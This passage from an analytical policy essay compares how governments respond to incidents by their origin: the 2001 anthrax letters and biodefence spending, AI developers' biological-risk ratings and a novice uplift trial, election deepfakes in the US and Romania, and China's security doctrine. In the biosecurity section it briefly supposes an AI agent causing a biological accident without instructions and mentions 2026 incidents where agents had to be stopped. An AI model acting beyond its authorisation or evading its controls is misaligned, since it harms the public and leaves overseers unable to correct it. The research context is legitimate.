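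Few drug companies would develop an anthrax treatment that might never have a buyer, so under Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, the government promised to be the buyer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion and released $885 million in 2004, $2.5 billion in 2005 and nearly $2.2 billion in 2009 (Sell and Watson 2013, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*). The law also let officials authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. The government cancelled the first large contract, worth $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, in 2006.

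### From Iraq to an Army laboratory

The letters seemed to come from a foreign enemy, because they carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". But investigators were unsure from the beginning. In October 2001 an FBI investigator told the Los Angeles Times (*Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*) that "nobody knows" who the sender was, and that it might be a disgruntled person in the United States or someone from Afghanistan, Russia or Iraq.

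Others were quicker to assign blame. Emptywheel's *Anthrax investigation timeline* records that Senator John McCain linked the letters to Iraq on 18 October. Eight days later, ABC News cited well-placed sources who said the spores contained bentonite, an additive the network associated with Iraq's weapons programme. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2008) describes how *The Weekly Standard* used these reports to attack the FBI for looking for a domestic culprit. The bentonite claim was wrong, and a later scientific review found silicon in the spores but no evidence that anyone had added it to make a better weapon.

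What the White House wanted is less clear. *Bush Pressured FBI to Blame al-Qaeda for Anthrax* (Cole, 2008) relays a claim that officials pressed the FBI to blame al-Qaeda, but a blog post written seven years later is weak evidence of what happened inside the FBI. In November 2001, by contrast, *The Weekly Standard* complained that the White House was resisting the theory that al-Qaeda or Iraq was responsible. Different officials may have wanted different things.

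The anthrax letters helped the case against Iraq even though Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not accuse Iraq of sending them. At the United Nations in February 2003, he held up a vial and reminded his audience that less than a teaspoon of anthrax had shut down the Senate. By then the FBI had been investigating Steven Hatfill, an American scientist, for months.

Hatfill was the wrong man. In 2007 genetic tests led investigators to a flask of spores, RMR-1029, at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and they concluded that Hatfill had never had access to it. They then turned to Bruce Ivins, the researcher who maintained the flask. The Department of Justice cites his unusual late hours in the laboratory before each mailing, his skill with the equipment and his fear that his work on an anthrax vaccine was about to fail. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while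 prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

No court ever tested that conclusion, and the scientific case for it has weakened somewhat. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask but did not rule out other sources. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for Congress, criticised the FBI's statistics and its controls over the samples it had collected for comparison, but took no position on Ivins. One test had a false-negative rate of 43 percent, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*, so it could have cleared another laboratory by mistake. In 2007 the FBI's own team recommended experiments to see whether the same mutations could arise elsewhere, but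 nobody did them, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. Many of Ivins's co-workers also doubt that he could have made the powder.

The FBI has answered that its case never relied on science alone. That is fair, since Ivins's late hours and access to the flask are separate from the genetic statistics, but their value as evidence still depends on the flask being the source. The evidence that the anthrax came from an American laboratory is stronger than the evidence against Ivins in particular. It is not conclusive, however, because tests on samples from one overseas site gave inconsistent signs of the same strain.

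### What outlasted the foreign suspects

Civilian biodefence funding stayed above its 2008 level in the two years after the FBI's announcement in August 2008. Leaving out BioShield, Sell and Watson put it at $5.46 billion in 2008, $6.00 billion in 2009 and $5.65 billion in 2010. This suggests that biodefence did not depend on fear of a foreign enemy. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes how Obama kept up the programmes that Bush had started.

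One reason is that the programmes had acquired other purposes. A 2006 law extended them to emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", as quoted in *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. The agency that grew out of the law later spent $959 million on new antibiotics. By 2014, 88 percent of the biodefence budget went to programmes that also served other goals. Laboratory staff and companies with drug contracts also want their work to continue.

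The domestic attribution did change the rules for insiders. In 2010 Obama ordered a review of the select-agent list that led to closer reliability checks on people working with the most dangerous agents. These checks addressed the threat from an insider like Ivins far better than a smallpox vaccine stockpile did.

Supporters of the post-2001 spending can point to gains. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts 11 new products in the emergency stockpile under BioShield, but notes that the programme's success is still disputed. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* lists eight regional research centres and two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories, all of which could also study natural diseases.

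Critics worry most about these same laboratories, because more of them means more people with access to dangerous germs and more chances for an accident. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack came from inside the biodefence programme, and the government responded by building more laboratories like the one where he worked. Safety lapses in 2014 and 2015, described by HSToday, led federal auditors to call for stronger oversight. In the best-known case, an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

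The other complaint is about priorities. In *Bioterrorism Research*, Miller quotes the Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow, who was "very upset by the focus on bioterrorism" and saw no coordination behind it. Prevention, such as stopping states and terrorists from acquiring weapons, accounted for less than 2 percent of federal spending between 2001 and 2008.

Critics who say biodefence took money from ordinary public health seem more right about local health departments than about science as a whole. Infectious-disease research gained a great deal. Local health departments did well at first, but *Giants on Clay Feet* calls the surge in laboratory spending brief, and the proposed federal grant for state and local preparedness in 2014 was 30 percent below its 2002 level. A smallpox campaign in 2003 also took up the departments' time. It aimed to vaccinate about half a million health workers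 and reached fewer than 40,000.

### How AI developers rate biological risk

AI developers began treating biological ability as a special danger before anyone had used their models in a biological attack. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. In July OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, a rating meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and used programs called classifiers to detect them and block the answers.

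By June 2026 the concern extended beyond novices. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Aum was a well-resourced threat actor, and it failed because it lacked the right agents or the knowledge to use them. A model that gave good scientific advice might help a group like that more than it would help a novice.

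Like the cyber ratings, the biological ratings depend on what a model can do, not on who uses it, and the companies assign them to their own products.

The best public check so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

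Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but too few people succeeded to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The results were consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The results on partial progress were slightly more worrying. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that success was rare, so it is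 more a reason for another trial than a finding in its own right.

One possible reason the AI helped so little is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent errors in the models' advice, which suggests that a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This finding is less reassuring than the headline result, because developers can correct a model's errors much more easily than students can learn manual skills.

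The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 let beginners make viruses. It is poor evidence about 2026 models and no evidence about trained biologists. No comparable public trial of newer models is known. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses don't infect people, and the researchers were experts.

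### Washington's mixed record on AI and biosecurity

Biological capability does not always trigger a security response, and the US government acted unevenly as AI models improved. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The same order ended federal funding for dangerous research on pathogens in China and other countries of concern. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration was reviving biosecurity work in August 2026 after cutting the departments responsible for it. New rules on ordering synthetic DNA followed in the autumn, and *Science* described experts' praise for them as tempered.

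Screening rules apply to customers in the United States as well as abroad, so they are closer to a shared-hazard policy than the ban on funding research in China is. Britain has gone further in that direction by funding work that helps against any outbreak, whatever its cause. Its £165 million biosecurity initiative includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development, with up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

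Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would require people to act before a crisis. The response to the anthrax letters in 2001 supports him on timing, because Congress wrote its rules while people were dying and the culprit was unknown. Congress also bought protection against smallpox, not only anthrax.

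### A lone attacker, an accident or a state

Since 2001, the United States has generally treated dangerous germs as a security matter, whoever holds them. The background checks cover American professors, and the FBI investigates any deliberate release. The Oregon and Kameido cases show that a biological attack gets this treatment only when somebody recognises it as an attack and officials have institutions through which they can respond. Many such institutions were created after the anthrax letters, so an AI-assisted attack today would come to security agencies' attention much sooner than the Oregon salmonella attack did.

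Even if the attacker were a lone domestic one, the use of AI would probably change who gets blamed. In 2001, nobody could accuse a company of teaching the sender how to make anthrax. If a future attacker had used an American chatbot, prosecutors would pursue the attacker and Congress would summon the developer, which could face demands for stronger safeguards or a pause. Politicians could blame China instead if the attacker had used a Chinese open-weight model, as in the hospital example.

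Location matters more for accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons. The American anthrax shipments of 2015 led to inquiries and tighter oversight, and few people outside the field remember them. The two cases differ greatly in death toll and in setting, since one involved a secret weapons plant and the other a careless defensive facility. But Soviet secrecy also did harm, because a government that lies about an accident gives its rivals good reason to suspect a weapon. In RAND's Viral Uplift game, players soon began discussing deterrence after an accidental release.

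An AI agent could in principle cause such an accident without anyone's instructions. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen. The control incidents of 2026 all happened on computers, where companies could stop the agents and read the logs afterwards, but nobody could recall a pathogen once it had been released.

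A state programme would change the response most, since it brings in treaties, sanctions and possibly war. Blocking a state's accounts would do less, because a government with its own scientists and models doesn't need ChatGPT. Threatening retaliation could deter a state, but only if it expected others to identify it as the attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats attribution as a form of deterrence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could help design agents that escape existing methods of attribution, though AI might also improve those methods. The FBI took seven years to settle on a suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, even though a US government laboratory had kept the strain since 1981. A president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack with an unfamiliar strain would need an answer much sooner.

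## Foreign and domestic deepfakes in politics

A deepfake is a realistic image or recording, made or altered with AI, of something that a person never said or did. It can quickly raise the question that the anthrax investigators spent years on, which is whether the culprit is foreign. A consultant in Ohio and an intelligence officer in Moscow can make a deepfake with much the same tools and aim it at the same voters. Deepfakes are therefore a fairly good test of whether origin alone changes how a government treats an incident.

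### A cloned president in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The voice used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told them to "save" their vote for the general election. The call also displayed a false caller ID number, according to the League of Women Voters, which sued over it.

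State investigators traced the calls to a Texas company in about two weeks. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls and had hired a magician to make the recording (NHPR, 2024). Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but he admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2024).

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million that September. Its chairwoman warned anyone planning something similar that "we will find you and you will pay". The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits callers from disguising their number to defraud or harm people. Kramer could have broken the same law by using a human impressionist instead of AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled a proposed $2 million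 fine for $1 million.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with impersonating a candidate and with voter suppression, which carried three and a half to seven years in prison, according to Fortune (2024). Everyone agreed that he was responsible for the robocalls, but his lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

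### Russian and Iranian operations in the same election

A different set of officials handled foreign operations in the 2024 election. In October, a video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots cast for Trump. Within about a day, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly announced that Russians had made it. Shortly before the vote, the FBI linked a fake video interview about fraud in Arizona to a Russian network. The video had at least 236,000 views before it came down, according to Népszava's *Az FBI szerint kamuvideókkal próbálnak beleszólni a választásba az oroszok*.

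In September, the Justice Department seized 32 internet domains used in a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, which imitated real news sites. It also charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, who allegedly channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American influencers. The Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two organisations the same day. Iran's main operation was a hack of the Trump campaign. The three agencies publicly blamed Iran in August, and prosecutors charged three members of its Revolutionary Guard in September.

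The foreign case most like the robocall involved the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that the Treasury tied to Russian military intelligence and sanctioned on 31 December. Among other things, the Treasury accused the center of manipulating a video to support baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

| | Biden robocall | Russian operations | Iranian operations |
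|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | State attorney general and FCC | Intelligence agencies, FBI, Justice Department and Treasury | The same |
| Legal instrument | Caller ID law and state election law | Domain seizures, indictments and sanctions | Indictments and sanctions |
| Party blamed | Kramer and the phone companies | Russian state media and intelligence | Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| Action demanded | Fines and prison | An end to the operations | An end to the operations |

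The domestic case was treated at least as harshly. Kramer faced years in prison and a fine that could ruin him, while sanctions had very little effect on a Moscow institute with no American bank account. Leal and Musgrave's respondents wanted harsh treatment for American hackers too. An incident's origin seems to have affected which officials took charge and what they called the problem much more than how severely they tried to punish it.

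The cases also differ in ways unrelated to origin. Kramer ran one stunt and confessed, whereas the Russian campaigns continued for years with state money. Most of the foreign cases in the table concern hidden payments, imitation websites or hacking, and involve little or no AI. Intelligence officials distinguish influence, which tries to change voters' minds, from interference with the voting itself, which they consider much worse. Unlike most of the Russian fakes, Kramer's misled people about how voting worked, which made it closer to interference.

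### Why the law separates them

The First Amendment protects much political lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, and a majority refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

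Laws against political deepfakes often fail this test. In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the committee, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too broad. Mondaq's *AI Restrictions In Political Ads* (2026) reports that courts have also overturned laws in California and Hawaii that lacked exemptions for satire. More than 30 states have laws on political deepfakes, but most only require a label. No federal law covers these advertisements.

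The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. But Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to request communist mail before the post office would deliver it. It is therefore much easier for the government to punish a Russian agency for making a video than to stop an American from watching it.

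Intelligence agencies are also limited in what they can do at home. The CIA has no police powers or internal security role, and Executive Order 12333 of 1981 bars intelligence agencies from collecting foreign intelligence in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. In 2024, the interagency process for deciding when officials should warn the public about influence operations covered only foreign ones, so intelligence analysts had little more to do once they concluded that a fake was domestic.

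Sanctions are designed to target foreign threats. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze assets in response to a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A 2018 executive order under the act declared foreign interference in elections a national emergency and authorised sanctions on foreign people who take part. The Treasury could not have used that order against Kramer, however widely he had spread the cloned Biden voice, because he is American.

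These rules explain much of the table without any assumption about what alarmed officials. Even a prosecutor who considered Kramer a greater threat than the Kremlin would have had to use caller ID law against him. Before anyone spoke about these incidents, the available legal tools had largely determined how officials would treat them, as Balzacq's version of securitization theory would suggest.

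### Public reactions to foreign help

Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, tested what Americans think of foreign governments that take sides in elections. In March and April 2018, they surveyed 2,948 adults, in a sample that resembled the population in gender, age, region and race. Each person read about a hypothetical 2024 presidential election involving China, Turkey or Pakistan, and was randomly assigned to one of four versions, in which the foreign country stayed out, endorsed a candidate, made a threat, or ran an operation to influence the result.

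Disapproval rose with the level of intervention. Five percent of people disapproved of a foreign country that stayed out, and an endorsement alone raised disapproval by 35 percentage points, according to the summary on Election Law Blog. People were more likely to condemn the intervention, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the country had sided with the other party. But they rejected military responses, even when their own party was the target. Similarly, in the experiments on cyberattacks, people rarely wanted force unless somebody had died.

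The partisan split matters most for AI incidents, since a foreign fake nearly always helps one side. In 2019, for example, ABC News asked Donald Trump whether he would accept damaging information about an opponent from a foreign government. "It's not interference," he replied. "They have information. I think I'd take it" (quoted in Tomz and Weeks, 2019, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*).

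The experiment does not show whether people react more strongly to a foreign fake than to the same fake by an American, because a foreign country was the only possible culprit. A researcher could test this by showing all participants the same deepfake and randomly attributing it to a party committee, a lone consultant, Russia or an allied country.

### The offices that closed in 2025

The separate treatment of foreign fakes relied on a small group of federal offices, and in 2025 the Trump administration closed or shrank most of them. In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the main foreign-agents law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department shut its office for countering foreign information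 manipulation, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to her agency, including its Foreign Malign Influence Center.

Officials defended the cuts as a way to protect free speech, arguing that work described as foreign-focused had become a cover for policing Americans. They had some basis for this. During the 2020 election, for example, CISA passed reports of false posts to social media companies without first establishing that the posts were foreign. But that is a better reason to ban passing on domestic posts than to close the offices. The offices also benefit Americans who are wrongly suspected, because an office that can identify a Russian fake can often establish that another fake isn't Russian.

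Russia was still making fakes, so these decisions can't reflect a change in where the fakes came from. A new administration had taken office with a different view of the danger. The officials who closed the offices saw the American government itself as the main threat to free elections.

By October 2026, cooperation between federal officials, states and companies had weakened, according to DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). Britain, by contrast, announced a National Centre for Information Defence in September to detect and disrupt information attacks by hostile states, according to Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates’ voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026).

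### Two sets of deepfakes of one candidate

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was the subject of both domestic and Russian fakes in 2026, so his case is quite a good test of the effect of the cuts.

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second advertisement in which a deepfake of James Talarico read out his old tweets and praised them in words he is not known to have said. Dale (2026), in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, quotes the forensics expert Hany Farid, who called it "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately spot the fake. A small, faint label disclosed the use of AI. Texas has one of the strictest deepfake laws in the country, with a penalty of up to a year in jail, but it covers only the 30 days before an election. The advertisement led to calls for federal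 legislation, but there is no known penalty for its release.

On 20 October, just after early voting began, a new account on X posted two videos in which a supposed former student baselessly accused Talarico of sexual assault. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one video, which reached roughly 857,000 views within a day. Researchers at Clemson University and the private companies Graphika and Alethea attributed the videos to Storm-1516, the Russian network that had targeted Tim Walz in 2024. X suspended the original account and one of the three large ones.

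In 2024, officials responded to the ballot video within about a day. This time, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico videos and a similar fake of Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, a partisan newsletter, found no statement from CISA, the FBI or the Director of National Intelligence blaming Russia by the night before the vote. The newsletter may have overlooked a statement that didn't suit its views, but no later report describes one either.

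The public heard about Russia's role mostly from other people. On 21 October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said after a classified briefing that Russia was "going after Democrats". They also complained that intelligence leaders had failed to deliver the reports on foreign meddling that the law required 120, 60 and 30 days before the election, according to KJZZ's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim* (2026). Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht* reports that unnamed officials confirmed to *The New York Times* that Doppelgänger was active again.

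Foreign origin therefore led to a joint announcement in 2024 and to official silence in 2026. Tomz and Weeks's finding offers one explanation, since the fakes hurt the opposition. But Warner and Himes said the intelligence showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* points out that Trump had also been easing sanctions on Russia in the preceding weeks. There may also have been too few people left whose job was to write the announcement. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

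The domestic and foreign fakes also differed in content and disclosure. The Republican committee put its name on its advertisement, labelled it and used mostly real quotations. The Russian videos were about an invented serious crime, and their source was concealed. A government might reasonably worry more about fakes like the Russian ones, whoever made them.

Domestic fakes were far more common than foreign ones. By the last weekend of the campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified nearly 300 advertisements made with AI, mostly by Republicans, with more than $187 million in spending, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Spending on such advertisements in 2024 was about $50,000. A week before the vote, only 27 percent of the advertisements counted so far had carried a disclaimer, according to Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This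 Election Is Built Around It* (2026). An advertisement by Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, showed an AI-generated Talarico editing the Bible.

Responses to domestic fakes were mainly legal and political. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that candidates sent lawyers' letters. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes an Oregon inquiry into a losing congressional candidate who had posted unlabelled videos of his opponent and called the complaint censorship. The White House was poorly placed to call political deepfakes dangerous in themselves, because it had published scores of AI-generated videos of its own.

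Whether a deepfake was foreign or domestic hardly came up when its makers were after money. In October the FBI warned that criminals were cloning candidates' voices to trick people into donating, and it treated them as fraudsters.

Talarico won his race. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters but that their efforts appeared minimal. In hindsight, the official silence looks less harmful, although nobody knew the result in October.

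### An election annulled in Romania

Romania has gone much further than the United States. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist friendly to Russia, won the first round of the country's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok. Ten days later, the president declassified intelligence files that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

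Coordinated accounts seem to have mattered more here than deepfakes, but the question was again whether the campaign was foreign or domestic. The files compared it with Russian operations in neighbouring countries but offered no public proof that Moscow had ordered it. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party then in government, had funded one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. How the party's money came to be used to promote a rival remains disputed. Prosecutors said in 2025 that they had found more evidence of Russian involvement, so the campaign may well have been both foreign and domestic.

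The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. This seems right, because an annulment is about the strongest exceptional measure a democracy can take over false content, and voters who can't see the evidence have to trust officials who may prefer another candidate. In February the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed the Romanian intelligence as "flimsy suspicions". The Romanian government saw an attack by Russia, while its US ally looked at much the same published evidence and saw an attack on democracy by Romanian judges.

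### When foreign and domestic are hard to separate

Foreign propagandists want Americans to distribute their material. Darren Linvill, who studies these campaigns at Clemson, says the Russians pay influencers much as a shoe company would. In 2024 an American who ran a pro-Trump account told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post a fake video about Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia. Others share such videos unpaid because they believe them. Adam Darrah, a former CIA analyst quoted in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025), considered the public's unwitting role one of the main lessons of the 2024 election.

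The legal distinction between foreign and domestic speech becomes difficult to apply once Americans share a deepfake made abroad, because they have constitutional protection that its foreign maker lacks. Officials can sanction the maker, charge people who hide foreign payments, and tell the public where the video came from, but they have little power over the copies Americans repost. Public attribution is probably the most useful of these measures, since it reaches people who would otherwise share the video in good faith and restricts nobody's speech.

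Domestic deception can also be mistaken for foreign interference. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, Americans opposed to the Republican Roy Moore ran a small deception experiment. According to an internal report that *The New York Times* obtained a year later, they planted the idea that Russian bots were supporting him. News outlets had covered his suspicious Russian-looking followers during the campaign. No AI was involved, but the operatives understood that apparent Russian support would damage Moore more than anything they could say about him in their own names.

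In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that emails attributed to Joe Biden's son Hunter had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", though they said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop the emails came from later proved to be his. Republicans have since cited the letter as a reason to distrust warnings about foreign influence, and anyone who closes an office that tracks such influence can cite it too.

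Commentators make a milder version of this mistake when nobody knows where a fake came from. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* discusses a viral fake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez talking about a jeans commercial. It says the origin is unknown, then immediately turns to how China, Russia and Iran exploit political divisions. It seems at least as likely that an American made the fake as a joke.

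Before the 2026 vote, Warner and Himes feared that Trump would falsely claim foreign interference in order to seize ballot boxes or reject the results. To prepare, they insisted that intelligence chiefs be reachable by phone on election day. If Trump announced an Iranian operation, Himes planned to go on television and say he had received no such information. The White House responded that Trump was protecting elections from fraud. The Wayfinder's *Why did election rumors lose steam in 2026?* (2026) found that Trump had contested none of the results by the morning after the election.

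## How China's government frames AI incidents

Unlike American law, Chinese security doctrine groups foreign and domestic deception together. Since 2014 the Communist Party has treated domestic and foreign dangers as one field. Its list of security matters is now so long that observers can learn little from seeing an AI incident on it.

### Twenty kinds of security

Xi Jinping introduced the comprehensive national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, which he heads. Zhang (2014), in *Xi outlines new strategy to protect nation*, reports that he warned China faced its most complicated situation ever, "internally and externally". In the official English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), he asked the Party to give security top priority partly to "secure its leadership role". The concept therefore covered threats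 to the Party's rule from the start.

A bilingual entry from Henan University sets out China's concept of national security. The people's security is its purpose, political security is its root, and economic security is its foundation. Military, cultural and social security support these, and China also relies on promoting international security. Political security means, above all, keeping the Communist Party in power. In 2017 a Party congress made the concept basic policy and told officials to plan for internal and external security together.

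Shen (2014), in *Framing China's National Security*, argued that Xi saw domestic factors as the greatest challenge for decades to come, and Jin (2015) also found more concern about domestic than international challenges. Many observers had expected the new commission to concentrate on foreign threats. A 2015 law defined national security as a condition in which the state's power, the people's welfare, economic development and other major interests are relatively free from internal or external danger.

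Xi named 11 fields of security in 2014. The list has since grown to 20, according to Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*, and AI and data are among the additions.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a rule about *anquan* may concern faulty brakes, foreign spies or both. English translators have to choose one word, and a reader who sees "AI security" in one document and "AI safety" in another may wrongly infer that the policy changed.

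### When AI joined the list

In May 2023 the commission called for better governance of the security of network data and AI. A year later, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set out economic and political reforms, told officials to create a system for overseeing AI safety. The instruction appears in the national security chapter of the plenum's resolution. It is in a passage on public safety that also covers workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biological risks, which are mostly hazards that need inspection, with few involving an enemy.

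In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, that China needed risk warnings and emergency responses for AI. In May the State Council Information Office published *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a full account of the government's security doctrine that includes a section on putting political security first. According to the abstract from the state news agency, Xinhua (2025), China also seeks common security with other countries as well as its own security.

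That September, a national standards committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published version 2.0 of the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that people might lose control of advanced AI and that models could spread knowledge useful for making weapons. It proposes grading risks by factors such as where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it. An official can assess all three without knowing who caused an incident or which country the model came from.

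The legislature then amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It also calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision. The amendments also add the Party's leadership and the comprehensive security concept to the law.

The national-security label is a poor guide to how officials will treat an AI incident in China. In securitization theory, the label matters because it permits measures that would otherwise break the rules. Invoking national security may give an American official the power to freeze assets or withhold evidence, but Chinese officials often have comparable powers already, since courts and newspapers can seldom obstruct their ordinary decisions. The agency that takes the case and the party it blames are therefore more informative than the label.

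### Robotaxis, rumours and foreign hackers

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello Auto struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, and trapped at least one underneath. Both went to hospital. Soon afterwards, Colville noted in *Qwen in Uganda; A Self-Driving Car Accident; China's SE Asia Expansion* that neither the police nor the company had issued a statement. An industry insider told Caixin magazine that this was probably the first Chinese self-driving accident with serious injuries. A few weeks earlier, a Hello Auto passenger in Zhuzhou had complained that the car hit a vehicle and kept going.

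Chinese authorities sometimes respond publicly to domestic accidents. In March 2025 three students died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi electric car hit a barrier seconds after its driver-assistance system had warned of an obstacle. The crash caused a national argument online. Within three weeks the industry ministry had told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and to test them properly before updating their software. The deaths and publicity seem to have moved the case from the local police to a national regulator, but the government still treated it as a product-safety issue.

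Chinese police deal with false content made within the country. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of a child trapped in rubble, and police detained a user who had linked it to the disaster. The First Amendment would have made it hard for American officials to punish someone for that.

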